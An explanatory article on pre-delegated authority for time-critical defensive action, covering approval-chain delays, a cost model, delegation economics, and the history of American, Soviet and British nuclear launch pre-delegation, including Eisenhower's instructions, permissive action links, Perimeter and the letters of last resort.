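# Pre-delegated authority and standing rules for time-critical defensive action

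## What advance authority is and why institutions grant it

Advance authority is permission to act that an institution gives before the event that calls for the action. A navy, for instance, can tell a ship's captain in peacetime that he may shoot back if an aircraft attacks him, so that he does not have to radio headquarters for permission during the attack. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a chapter comparing nuclear and cyber operations, point out that some version of this is as old as warfare. For centuries, naval commanders sailed with orders that set out, in varying detail, what their governments expected of them while no message could reach them.

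Radio and satellites ended most of that isolation, but weapons also became faster. Air-defence crews, military hackers and the administrators of company networks all work under such permissions. Some American generals held them for nuclear weapons during part of the Cold War. Other permissions are now built into software, so a program that blocks a suspicious internet address carries out a decision that somebody made weeks earlier. A newer question is whether AI systems should have this authority to stop attacks by other AI systems.

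Feaver and Geers give three reasons why governments considered advance authority for nuclear weapons, and find the same reasons in cyber conflict. An attack may be over before a leader hears of it, it may take a form nobody foresaw, and the technology may be so specialised that only a small trained group can respond competently. The second reason is awkward because an institution that cannot foresee an attack will also struggle to write down the conditions for responding to it.

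### Where the time goes

An approval chain is the sequence of people who must agree before anyone acts. It takes time at five stages. A person or sensor must notice the event and judge it to be an attack (detection). Someone reports it upward (reporting). Whoever receives the report asks lawyers, allies and other agencies for their views (consultation). A person with the authority to decide approves or refuses action (decision). Someone then sends the decision down to a person who can carry it out (transmission).

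Joint Staff J7's *Authorities* (2016), a paper by trainers who observe American military headquarters, shows how many people can be involved when a commander needs wider permission to use force than the standing rules give him. A working group led by operations or planning officers drafts the request, with lawyers, policy advisers and experts from other agencies taking part. The request goes up with its justification, an authorisation message comes back, and the commander adds his own guidance for the units below. The trainers saw staffs start this process only when events forced them to, and the rules then lagged behind the operation.

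In an invented example, detection takes 2 minutes, reporting 20, consultation 60, decision 30 and transmission 8, or two hours in all. Advance authority removes the last four stages from the emergency, which saves 118 minutes. It does not speed up detection, so it does not help an institution that is slow because nobody notices attacks. Consultation and decision still happen, but before the event they concern. The drawback is that leaders authorise action, as Feaver and Geers put it, "without knowing exactly when and how it will be used".

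### Lending authority and passing it on

Pre-delegation is permission that a superior gives a named subordinate in advance to take a specified action under specified conditions without asking again. It differs from an order given during an attack, when the superior hears the facts and decides that particular case. It also differs from devolution, in which a leader's authority passes to a successor because the leader is dead or unreachable.

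The difference matters for the American presidency. If a president dies, his powers pass to the vice president, then to the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the cabinet officers in turn. Feaver and Geers doubt that this would work in a nuclear war, which might kill many of these people at once and leave the powers with someone who had never studied the war plans. They reserve the word "devolution" for a military alternative, in which command of the forces passes to the secretary of defense and then down through the senior officers. They object that this has a weak legal basis and could produce "multiple presidents" if communications with one of the claimants came back and then failed again.

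Pre-delegation avoids that problem because the superior lends part of his authority, as small a part as he likes, and keeps the right to take it back. A rough way to distinguish pre-delegation from devolution is to ask what happens when the superior is back in contact. He resumes command under pre-delegation, whereas after devolution two people may each have a claim to it.

Usage elsewhere is looser. FEMA, the American disaster agency, uses "devolution" to mean moving an organisation's authority and duties from its usual staff and building to another staff and building, according to a notice about FEMA's template from WaterISAC, a security information centre for water utilities. FEMA's *Devolution Planning and Operations Introduction* lists orders of succession and delegations of authority as separate items that a plan must contain.

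Advance authority may permit an action or require it. Joint Staff J7 notes that the official definition of rules of engagement (a military's orders on when and how its forces may use force) contains the word "will", but recommends reading it as a permission, so the holder may assess the situation and hold fire. An automated rule leaves no such discretion, because the machine acts every time the condition appears, even when a sensible person would not.

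### The six parts of a grant

Any advance grant has to settle six things. The example in the table is invented.

| Part | What it settles | Example: a hospital's computer network |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Who may act | The engineer on night duty |
| Trigger | What must happen first | Files on three machines become unreadable within ten minutes |
| Permitted action | What the holder may do | Disconnect the affected machines |
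| Limits | What stays forbidden even then | Intensive-care equipment stays connected |
| Reporting duty | Whom the holder tells, and how soon | A call to the head of IT within fifteen minutes |
| Withdrawal | How the permission ends | The head of IT can revoke it at any time; it lapses after a year |

American law already requires several of these for ordinary presidential business. Under section 301 of Title 3 of the U.S. Code, a president who delegates a function to a department head or another Senate-confirmed official must do so in writing and publish the delegation in the Federal Register. He may attach any conditions and limits he thinks advisable, may revoke the delegation at any time, and remains responsible for what the official does. Feaver and Geers observe that no president ever published the nuclear delegations. There is a practical reason for secrecy, since an enemy who knows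 what triggers the authority and who holds it can work out how to defeat the arrangement, but a publicly known grant deters better than a hidden one.

The trigger is the hardest part to write. One that is too exact will exclude the real emergency, while one that is too loose in effect lets the holder decide policy. Institutions must also decide how far down the hierarchy the holder should sit, because people lower down see more of the local facts and less of everything else. The authority can also be hard to withdraw. In theory, a nuclear commander's borrowed authority ends as soon as he can reliably talk to the president again, but Feaver and Geers expect that to be difficult in a fast-moving crisis. Domestic Preparedness, a trade journal for emergency managers, warns that people may assume their expanded authority too early and put themselves and those around them at risk. It recommends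 spelling out conditions and limits fully and requiring the holder to try to tell command that he has taken over.

### The always/never dilemma

The tension in such grants is easiest to see with nuclear weapons. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies civilian control of the military, named it the always/never dilemma. A nuclear weapon must always work when a legitimate authority orders its use and never go off otherwise. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) calls the "always" side positive control and the "never" side negative control. Measures that strengthen one tend to weaken the other. For example, a lock that needs a code from the capital protects against a rogue officer, but it also makes the weapon unusable if the capital is destroyed.

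Feaver and Geers add civilian control as a third demand, stricter for nuclear weapons than for any others, and call the three together a trilemma. In their view, pre-delegation favours "always" at the expense of the other two. It is meant for the case in which every link to the political leadership has failed, so the commander must already hold everything that a valid launch order requires. He can therefore make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone below him, and only his integrity prevents misuse.

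According to an essay in War on the Rocks, states have moved back and forth between delegative postures, which let commanders decide to use nuclear weapons, and assertive ones, which reserve that decision for top leaders. President Eisenhower's instructions of the 1950s, which let commanders use nuclear weapons when there was no time to ask him, were delegative. Feaver and Geers think the case for delegation is much stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped air-defence missiles, than for offensive ones. A defensive weapon is useful only for a very short time, and unauthorised defensive shots would mostly explode over American and Canadian territory, putting less pressure on an enemy to escalate.

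### A break-even model

That comparison turns on two quantities, the cost of waiting and the cost of a mistake, and simple arithmetic can set them side by side. Call it a false action when the holder acts on a false trigger, that is, when the condition appears to be met and is not. Advance authority pays when

harm per minute × minutes saved > false actions per real attack × harm of one false action

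The left side is what the grant saves in each real attack, and the right side is what it costs in mistakes over the same period. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack does $10,000 of damage a minute and the grant saves the 118 minutes worked out above, or $1.18 million per attack. If the permitted action is to disconnect some computers, and doing it wrongly costs $200,000, the grant saves money as long as there are fewer than 5.9 false actions for each real attack. The holder could be wrong far more often than right and the grant would still be worth having. If the permitted action is violent and a false action costs $500 million, the grant saves money only if there is less than about one false action per 424 real attacks.

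The ratio of false actions to real attacks depends on how rare attacks are, as well as on how good the holder is. Suppose a holder takes ten false actions a year. If there are five real attacks a year, the ratio is 2 and the disconnection grant is easily worthwhile. If there is one real attack every ten years, the ratio is 100 and the grant is not worthwhile, even with the same person and the same sensor. In the violent case, 424 attacks would take 4,240 years at one attack a decade, so no institution could learn from experience whether its holder was that reliable.

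The inequality assumes that the approval chain would stop every false action and never stop a justified one. Real chains approve some false actions and refuse some justified ones. If the chain would have approved half of the false actions anyway, the grant adds only the other half, and the break-even point in the disconnection case rises from 5.9 to 11.8. Suppose instead that the chain stops every false action but refuses one justified response in ten, and that an attack nobody stops costs $10 million more than one stopped at once. The average saving is then 0.9 × $1.18 million plus 0.1 × $10 million, or about $2.06 million, and the break-even point is about 10.3.

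Both corrections strengthen the case for the grant, but the calculation also omits factors that weaken it. Senior people may choose a better response than the one the grant permits. An attacker who learns the trigger can set it off on purpose. A false action against a foreign state can start the conflict it was meant to prevent, so the possible harm has no fixed limit. Damage may also come all at once, and a holder who needs two minutes to act prevents none of the damage from an attack that finishes in one. Finally, the calculation treats 2,500 mistakes costing $200,000 each as equal to one costing $500 million, which few governments would accept.

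The limits, the reporting duty and the power to withdraw all affect the right-hand side. Suppose a wrong disconnection costs $1,000 a minute and lasts 200 minutes, which gives the $200,000 above. If the engineer has to report at once and a superior can reconnect the machines after 20 minutes, the mistake costs $20,000 and the break-even point rises from 5.9 to 59. This works only for reversible actions, whose effects people can undo at modest cost.

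### When an informed subordinate should decide

Economists have studied the related question of when a boss in a firm should let a better-informed employee decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about a proposal will usually approve it, since her own choice would probably be worse, so the employee has real authority even though the boss keeps formal authority.

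Their model measures what she gives up by delegating. She learns the facts with probability E, and the employee learns them with probability e. Her best project is worth B to her, and the employee's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where the fraction α measures how closely their interests agree. Leaving aside the cost of her own investigation, she can expect EB + (1 − E)eαB if she keeps the right to decide and eαB + (1 − e)EB if she delegates. For the same E and e, the difference is Ee(1 − α)B, so her right to overrule is worth something only when both of them know the facts and they disagree.

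With invented values of 0.9 for e and 0.8 for α, a boss who is informed nine times in ten loses about 16 per cent of B by delegating. A boss who is informed one time in twenty, which is closer to the position of a minister two minutes into an attack, loses less than 1 per cent. Aghion and Tirole also find that delegation makes the employee work harder to learn the facts, because nobody can overrule him.

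In one model of urgent decisions, a boss investigates an employee's proposal after it arrives, and each day of checking costs a day of profit. The less time the project has, the less time she spends checking, and if she trusts the employee enough, she approves the proposal without checking at all. An approval chain therefore catches fewer false actions when decisions are urgent, so advance authority gives up less protection than it seems to.

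The model leaves out the mistake that matters most in defence, which is believing in an attack that is not happening. An employee in the model either knows the facts perfectly or knows that he does not, in which case he recommends doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole also assume for most of the paper that the employee's favourite project does the boss some good. They name the possibility of very bad decisions as a reason for her to keep formal authority, and that reason plainly applies to nuclear weapons.

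They describe contingent delegation, which falls between full delegation and none. The employee starts without approval, and the boss can stop the project later. Stopping it has a cost, so she does it only if the project is bad enough. The hospital engineer's grant has this form, but authority to launch a missile cannot, because nobody can call the missile back.

Researchers disagree about how much a veto is worth. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a boss does better to delegate to an informed subordinate than to ask for his advice, unless their conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty, and that keeping a veto usually leaves her worse off unless the conflict is extreme. According to Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, this is because a biased adviser distorts his reports,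 and the boss loses more from the distortion than she would from his slightly biased decisions. A reply, *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, presents a model in which the boss does better with a veto when it makes the subordinate drop poor proposals he would otherwise have carried out, provided such proposals are likely enough. If that is right, counting the requests an approval chain refuses will understate its value, because the chain also deters requests.

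Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof also note that Dessein's result can fail when the subordinate's bias depends on something only the subordinate can see. They tested this in a laboratory game in which a worker knew which of four states held. In three states the worker and the manager wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. The manager could keep the decision and listen to the worker's message, or delegate it and choose which of three projects to allow. Theory predicts that a manager who delegates will allow all three projects when the chance of agreement is above 70 per cent, two when it is between about 52 and 70 per cent, and only one below that. Managers who delegated did set tighter limits as conflict became more likely. However, the decision to delegate had no significant consistent relation to how well interests agreed. Many managers kept the decision and relied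 on messages, which were more honest than the simpler versions of the theory predict. The game involved no urgency, so it is better evidence of how people set limits than of whether they would delegate in an emergency.

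## Advance authority to use American nuclear weapons

From 1956 onward, American presidents gave a small group of senior officers permission to use nuclear weapons without a further order, and kept the details secret for decades. Most of what the public knows comes from the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that requests and publishes government documents. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use* (Burr, 2001) published the central text eight years after the Archive first asked for it.

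In March 1956 President Eisenhower approved a policy statement under which the armed forces would use nuclear weapons as he authorised. The President and the Bomb, an online collection of documents, reproduces the statement's last sentence, which reserved for him the decision on what permission to give in advance. He gave some advance permission a month later.

### Air defence of American territory

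The first grant concerned Soviet bombers. Eisenhower had asked a panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of MIT, to study the danger of surprise attack, and the panel reported in February 1955. According to the National Security Archive (2010), the panel thought the time between detecting bombers and having to fire at them was too short and too hectic for anyone to obtain presidential approval. It recommended nuclear warheads as the main armament of American air defence, because a large blast makes up for poor aim, and wanted the military to have authority to fire them at once. The panel saw little danger to people below because the warheads were small and would explode high up, and all of them together would roughly equal one strategic bomb.

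Eisenhower signed the authorisation in April 1956, and detailed instructions to the air-defence forces followed in December. By 1961 air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal.

General Earle Partridge, who commanded continental air defence, disclosed the secret authority in September 1957, when a magazine asked whether he needed the president's permission to fire. He answered that the president had already approved the use of any weapon if a hostile aircraft was in the system. When a newspaper repeated this a year later, the Pentagon asked him why he was still talking about it after a message had withdrawn his command's permission to discuss it. Partridge replied that the wording had left him unsure whether the message applied to his command. The deputy secretary of defense sympathised and arranged for clearer rules. The mistake was harmless, but a general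 with nuclear authority had misread a written instruction from his superiors.

A more serious problem appeared in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet bombers were in Cuba, so General John Gerhart, head of North American air defence, sent a battalion of Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missiles to the Miami area. The rules for Florida allowed only conventional explosives. Gerhart asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, whether those rules overrode his standing permission, and pointed out that most Nike-Hercules units had no conventional warheads. The Joint Chiefs kept the conventional-only rule for Florida unless events elsewhere indicated an attack. An officer in their war room then had to ask what the batteries around the country carried, and was told that there were two conventional warheads at each of 34 sites, although the battalion bound for Florida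 had them on all 72 of its missiles. Extending the Florida rule to the whole country would have disarmed most of the force.

### The 1957 authorisation and the 1959 instructions

In May 1957 Eisenhower signed a broader authorisation that also covered responding to attacks on American forces abroad and retaliating for a nuclear attack on the United States. Officials at the State and Defense Departments took about two more years to turn it into instructions, which Eisenhower kept revising until May 1960. In late 1959 the Joint Chiefs prepared versions for the heads of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers and missiles, and of the European and Atlantic commands.

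The Joint Chiefs called the commanders who held advance authority "Authorizing Commanders". The National Security Archive (2001) reports that the secretary of defense also held it, and could order retaliation if neither the president nor a successor could be reached. All of them could act only when the urgency of the situation "clearly does not permit" a decision by the president, a clause that Feaver and Geers quote in their chapter title.

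The trigger had several layers. Burr lists the attacks that could qualify:

- a submarine launching missiles at the United States;
- an air or missile attack on a major American force;
- a major assault on an area abroad that major American forces occupied;
- a nuclear attack on the United States itself.

An attack on forces abroad qualified only if the enemy evidently meant to put them out of action, which excluded border skirmishes. The attack could be conventional. If Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could have used nuclear weapons first.

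The next layer was failed communication, which the Joint Chiefs defined most fully for retaliation. The *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, lets only the president order retaliation unless immediate contact between him and the Defense Department has become impossible. A further provision covers the case in which the commander cannot reach the Joint Chiefs either. A nuclear attack must also have occurred and been authenticated by procedures the president had approved.

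The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* contains unusually specific directions for the Atlantic commander. He had to identify in advance every possible means of establishing contact and use them when necessary. Only after he had established that communication was impossible could he "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States". He could therefore assume an attack without direct evidence of one, so the quality of his radio links mattered a great deal.

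A commander's authority depended on the kind of attack. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, summarised the rules for Johnson in September 1964. They were still essentially those of 1959. The table is based on the National Security Archive's account of his memorandum and the related instructions.

| Situation | Duty to consult the president first | What the commander could strike |
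|---|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines about to attack the United States | None | The attackers, in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas |
| Soviet attack on American forces abroad | Every effort consistent with preserving his command | The attacking forces, but not Soviet territory |
| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | The same | Soviet territory, on the order of the head of Strategic Air Command |

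The middle row kept a battle in Europe from automatically becoming an attack on the Soviet homeland. It would have worked only if Soviet leaders had also been willing to fight a limited nuclear war, and their public statements suggested that they were not.

The Joint Chiefs also confined nuclear use to "circumstances of grave necessity" and told commanders to respect agreements with the countries from which they would fire. A February 1957 draft, described in Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, barred nuclear weapons against minor attacks and limited their size, number and military targets to what was necessary. It also required a commander who used them to report to the president immediately. It is unclear whether that requirement remained in 1959, because the section on responsibilities and procedures is blank in the published version of the instructions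 to Strategic Air Command.

The permission ended when contact with the president or his stand-in resumed, and the Atlantic commander had to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command as an analyst at the RAND Corporation, told The Real News Network that even the president could not reverse an attack once it had begun.

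### What remains secret

The Office of the Historian's edition of the three memoranda omits 13 of their 29 pages and parts of many others, including the subject line of the *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*. The 2001 release filled some of these gaps, but Burr reports that the Defense Department's representative apparently objected to full publication because some passages related to war plans still in effect. Details of who could read the instructions were also still secret then.

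### Why Eisenhower accepted the risk

The main fear was that an attack would paralyse the American response. Ellsberg (2009), in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, writes that the delegation guarded against both a strike on Washington and presidential incapacity, a real concern because Eisenhower had suffered a heart attack and a stroke in office. Deterrence was another reason for delegation. American and NATO planners expected to use nuclear weapons early in any major war in central Europe, so forbidding commanders to use them when cut off would have contradicted that strategy. In Burr's reading, Eisenhower tolerated the dangers of delegation because he believed Soviet leaders would not choose their own destruction. Eisenhower regarded the use of small warheads against military targets far from cities as much less serious than a general nuclear attack.

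Eisenhower also trusted his senior commanders, though he was careful about what they would read. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that delegating to a "local commander" would be "getting pretty far out", but he conceded that the need for speed might require more delegation. He wanted only six or seven top commanders to see the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which might then try to restrict American nuclear weapons or even expel American forces.

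In November 1959 Eisenhower wrote that the wording of the orders must not amount to "giving license" to the Pentagon and the commanders. He asked to approve any supplementary guidance himself, and he wanted the deputy secretary of defense to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the letter and spirit of the orders. These precautions addressed misunderstanding and carelessness, but did much less about a false trigger, because a commander who understood his orders perfectly could still be wrong about what had happened in Washington.

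### How the authority spread downward

In December 1958 Eisenhower insisted that commanders not pass the authority down, for instance to the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. Ellsberg says that Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, delegated his authority anyway, to officers below him, for use if they lost contact with headquarters. Ellsberg learned this as a member of a Navy-sponsored team that visited every command post in the region in 1959 and 1960, with Felt's permission to talk to anyone and see anything. The link between Washington and Hawaii failed about once a day on average, as did the link between Hawaii and the western Pacific.

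The account rests on Ellsberg's word. The three instructions to commanders in the historians' edition do not include one for the Pacific, and Ellsberg dates Eisenhower's delegation to 1958, a year before those instructions. But his account fits other evidence from the region. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Far East Command Standing Operating Procedure No 1 for Atomic Operations*, the American commander in the Far East had a procedure by 1956 for delegating to his subordinate commanders the authority to use the weapons allotted to their missions. He expected to receive that authority himself once a large enough war began. A 1977 newspaper report, *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, quotes Ellsberg on a major at Kunsan in South Korea who had twelve aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and "felt he could order these planes into action" against Russia and China. Even if the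 major lacked that authority, his belief that he had it might have led him to order the planes into action if an enemy attack seemed to be under way and the telephone was dead.

If a communications link fails every day, a trigger that depends on lost contact is more dangerous in a crisis than on a quiet day, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the link is down for one hour in every 24, and an attack would certainly cut it. An officer who finds the line dead should then multiply the odds of an attack by about 24. On a quiet day, odds of one to a million become one to about 42,000, and he can safely wait for the line to come back. In a crisis, if he already puts the odds at one to a thousand, they become one to about 42. An officer with twelve hydrogen bombs would find those odds frightening, even though the line has almost certainly just failed again.

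The Atlantic commander's duty to try every means of contact was therefore important. If he had three links, each down one hour in 24 and failing independently, all three would be down by chance only one hour in 13,824. In a crisis, their joint silence would be strong evidence that the cause was not chance. But links that share a cable, a relay station or a patch of disturbed atmosphere fail together, and then three dead lines may be little more evidence than one. Ellsberg similarly observed that outages were especially dangerous during confrontations such as the one over the Taiwan Strait in 1958.

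### Bundy's warning and the coded locks

Ellsberg says he briefed Bundy on all this in January 1961, in the new administration's first weeks. On 30 January Bundy warned Kennedy that under the existing policy a subordinate who faced a large Russian military action and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". The briefing may have prompted the warning, though Ellsberg does not claim it did.

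Kennedy did not change the instructions. *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), from the National Security Archive, notes that they stayed in force through the Berlin crisis and the Cuban missile crisis. In January 1963 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told colleagues that pre-delegation was not in the American interest. He feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and he wanted only the president to decide on a response. But fourteen months later he recommended that Johnson renew the instructions.

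Kennedy did act on the weapons themselves. In 1961 a government task force urged priority for a "permissive link", a combination lock on the warhead that custodians could open only with a number sent to them when firing was authorised. The task force, whose paper the National Security Archive holds, also feared that an enemy might destroy the weapons before anybody could release them, because the command posts in Europe were so vulnerable. The lock helped prevent unauthorised use, but it did not help with the other half of the always/never dilemma, which was ensuring that the weapons could be fired when ordered.

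In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, whether in American or allied hands. His order, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with an assessment by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who set out four purposes a lock might serve:

1. stopping a single deranged person;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
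3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle;
4. making the weapons useless to a group or a foreign power that seized them.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably protect decisively against a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. The fourth purpose could not be achieved until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tampered with the lock. Aircraft bombs and longer-range missile warheads would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs would temporarily use a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the weapon needed to work. Wiesner had no solution for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon too small for the equipment to fit easily. The programme would cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964. It received the highest national priority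 in March 1963, according to The President and the Bomb's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*. The locks became known as permissive action links, or PALs.

PALs and pre-delegation can coexist. Wiesner pointed out that officers at any level of command could hold the codes, and that in an emergency headquarters could release them to the custodian in the field, which would restore the old state of readiness. A lock therefore stops everyone below the person who has the code, but it does not stop a commander with advance authority, because that commander must already have the code. The 1962 order also covered only NATO weapons, so it did not apply to the aircraft in Korea and Okinawa that had alarmed Ellsberg.

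### Johnson's renewal and the change of 1968

Johnson discussed updated instructions, code-named "Furtherance", with the Joint Chiefs on 4 March 1964 and approved them later that month on the understanding that they were basically the same as Eisenhower's. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes notes that Johnson's military aide took at the meeting, according to which authority went to the vice president if officers could not reach the president, and to McNamara if there was no vice president. The vice presidency was vacant in March 1964, and by law the Speaker of the House was next in line for the presidency. The officials managing the instructions had thus confused delegation of the president's authority with succession to the presidency.

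During that year's election campaign Johnson denied that any such delegation existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

*Notes of the Meeting*, the National Security Archive's record of a meeting on 14 October 1968, records Defense Secretary Clark Clifford explaining the orders that would apply if the country were attacked and the president were dead or missing. Commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked, and to use nuclear weapons even in response to a conventional attack. Clifford recommended that the response go to one country and that commanders be able to limit it, since the attack might be accidental. He also wanted them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. National Security Adviser Walt Rostow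 called the change essential and the old orders "dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and President Johnson approved the change the next day.

This is hard to reconcile with Bundy's summary of 1964, in which presidents had carefully kept some kinds of attack from leading to a general war. Burr does not know which war plan Clifford meant, and the 1964 text is still mostly blank. On Clifford's account, though, the commanders had so little choice that they could have caused a catastrophe by obeying. Debate about pre-delegation usually concerns a different risk, that an officer will exceed his authority.

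According to Ellsberg's memoir, the Joint Chiefs estimated in 1961 that carrying out the general war plan would kill 325 million people in the Soviet Union and China within six months. They were answering a question he had drafted for the White House. A second answer brought the worldwide total to roughly 600 million. Ellsberg thinks that total was far too low, because the planners left out deaths from fire.

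The 1968 revision also set out how the "personal authority" of the heads of the air-defence, strategic, Pacific and European commands would pass to others if those commanders were unavailable. By then, presidents had officially accepted a form of what Eisenhower had resisted, the transfer of nuclear authority to someone below the officer he had chosen. A named successor to a dead commander is still easier to control than a chain of subordinates who each act when they lose communications.

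### The present position

The public record is sparser after 1968. Burr found no evidence of whether President Nixon kept Johnson's version. Ellsberg told reporters in 1977 that he had heard Nixon renewed it with modifications. Bruce Blair, a Brookings Institution analyst and historian of nuclear command, concluded that pre-delegation continued at least until the late 1980s, and he later said that President Clinton rolled it back around 1993. In 1998, however, the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said that some elements of it were still in place. The White House would not comment.

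In *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict*, Hayes (2026) reports that a 2017 email at Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces today, based the authority to release weapons on the statutes that determine who may exercise the president's powers. That is consistent with a system that relies on finding a living successor and delegates no such authority to generals in advance. It does not rule out a secret exception, and Burr wrote in 2012 that there was still no public record of whether pre-delegation had survived.

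### Launch under attack

Launch under attack is another way to respond before an attack destroys the means of responding. The president orders missiles to fire after sensors detect incoming warheads but before the warheads land. This keeps the decision with him and prevents the American missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but he must decide within minutes.

The time a president has to decide depends on how much warning he gets. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* draws on a Joint Chiefs' history of command systems, which describes how high-altitude explosions and the electrical pulses they cause could cut the warning to as little as seven minutes. If officers need three minutes to assess the warning and reach the president, and crews need two to launch, he has two minutes to decide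 whether to order a strike that would kill millions of people. In 1978, a scientific advisory board warned that arrangements for the president's survival were "critically deficient".

The "football", the briefcase carried everywhere with the president, exists for such moments. According to the National Security Archive (2018), the Russian president Boris Yeltsin proposed in 1994 that both countries get rid of theirs, and Clinton declined because the football was an important symbol of civilian control of the military. In a launch under attack, a civilian still gives the order but has much less room for judgement, because a president with two minutes can do little except accept or reject what his officers tell him.

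A president who launches under attack also has weaker evidence than Eisenhower demanded of his commanders. Eisenhower wanted it to be very clear that an officer who retaliated without him knew that a nuclear attack had actually occurred, whereas the president would have only sensor reports. In March 1958, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, the Air Force chief of staff told the Joint Chiefs that he expected future warning radars to show false targets. He was willing to send up bombers on such a warning because they could turn back if it proved false, but he was not willing to launch missiles, which could not.

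## Nuclear launch when the leader cannot give the order

A leader has less reason to launch on a radar warning if he is confident that somebody will retaliate after his death. Eisenhower's instructions gave that task to American generals. The Soviet Union built a system that would pass it to officers in a bunker, and British prime ministers leave sealed instructions for submarine captains. North Korea has enacted a law that provides for automatic retaliation. Pakistani officials say they keep nuclear decisions at the centre, but outside analysts doubt that they could do so in a war.

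### The Soviet Perimeter system

On 13 November 1984 the Soviets fired two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart. According to Blair (1993), they were rehearsing Perimeter, a secret system they had devised in the 1970s so that a sudden strike could not paralyse their nuclear forces. American intelligence tracked the missiles, but the launches looked like an ordinary test. Western writers often call Perimeter the "dead hand".

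The most useful account of how Dead Hand worked comes from Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build it. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* and Gizmodo report what he told journalists in 2009. The last step below comes from Beudot's article *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, in a student history journal.

1. A high-ranking official switches the system on, usually because tension with the United States has risen. Until then it does nothing.
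2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitor Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion.
3. If the sensors register an attack, the program tries to contact the political and military leaders.
4. If it cannot reach them, authority to launch passes to the officers on duty in an underground bunker.
5. Command missiles then fly some thirty miles up and broadcast launch codes to the surviving intercontinental missiles, which take off even if their own crews are dead.

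In Yarynich's account, human officers have the authority to launch, and Beudot puts their number at three. The steps before and after their decision are automated. Sensors replace the people who would report an attack, and command missiles replace the silo crews who would carry out the order. This automation helps reconcile Yarynich's account with Blair's 1993 article, which described thousands of warheads that could be "launched automatically" once the top commanders were dead. The popular picture is still of a machine that needs no people.

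Those officers would have little information on which to base a refusal if their instruments showed nuclear explosions and nobody in Moscow answered. Eisenhower tried to limit the launch decision to a few top commanders, whereas Perimeter would have given it to whoever was on shift.

Yarynich's account is credible because he worked on the system, but he was describing the Soviet version. General Sergei Karakaev, commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed, and Russian state media have suggested that engineers later connected it to early-warning radar. If so, it may now respond to predicted explosions as well as actual ones, though a prediction is weaker evidence of an attack than a detected explosion.

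### Britain's letters of last resort

A new British prime minister receives a briefing on the destructive power of the Trident missile and then handwrites four identical letters, according to Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026). The letters go to the commanders of the four Vanguard-class submarines, and each submarine keeps its copy in a safe inside another safe, according to Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

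A captain may open the letter only if Britain has suffered an attack and no orders are coming. The crew first runs a series of checks. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* lists listening for radio transmissions among them. Another reported check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. In 1983, captains of the older Polaris submarines could open their envelopes after an evident nuclear attack, or after four hours without any British naval broadcast.

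Commentators usually give four possible instructions, which the Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics* sets out:

- fire at particular targets;
- do not fire;
- use your own judgement;
- hand the submarine over to an ally.

No official source has confirmed the list. Pashby reports in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* that the Ministry of Defence, answering a freedom-of-information request in 2026, said it held no information on the options. James Callaghan, who held office from 1976 to 1979, is the only prime minister to have discussed his choice. He favoured firing as an absolute last resort, though he would have regretted it had he survived.

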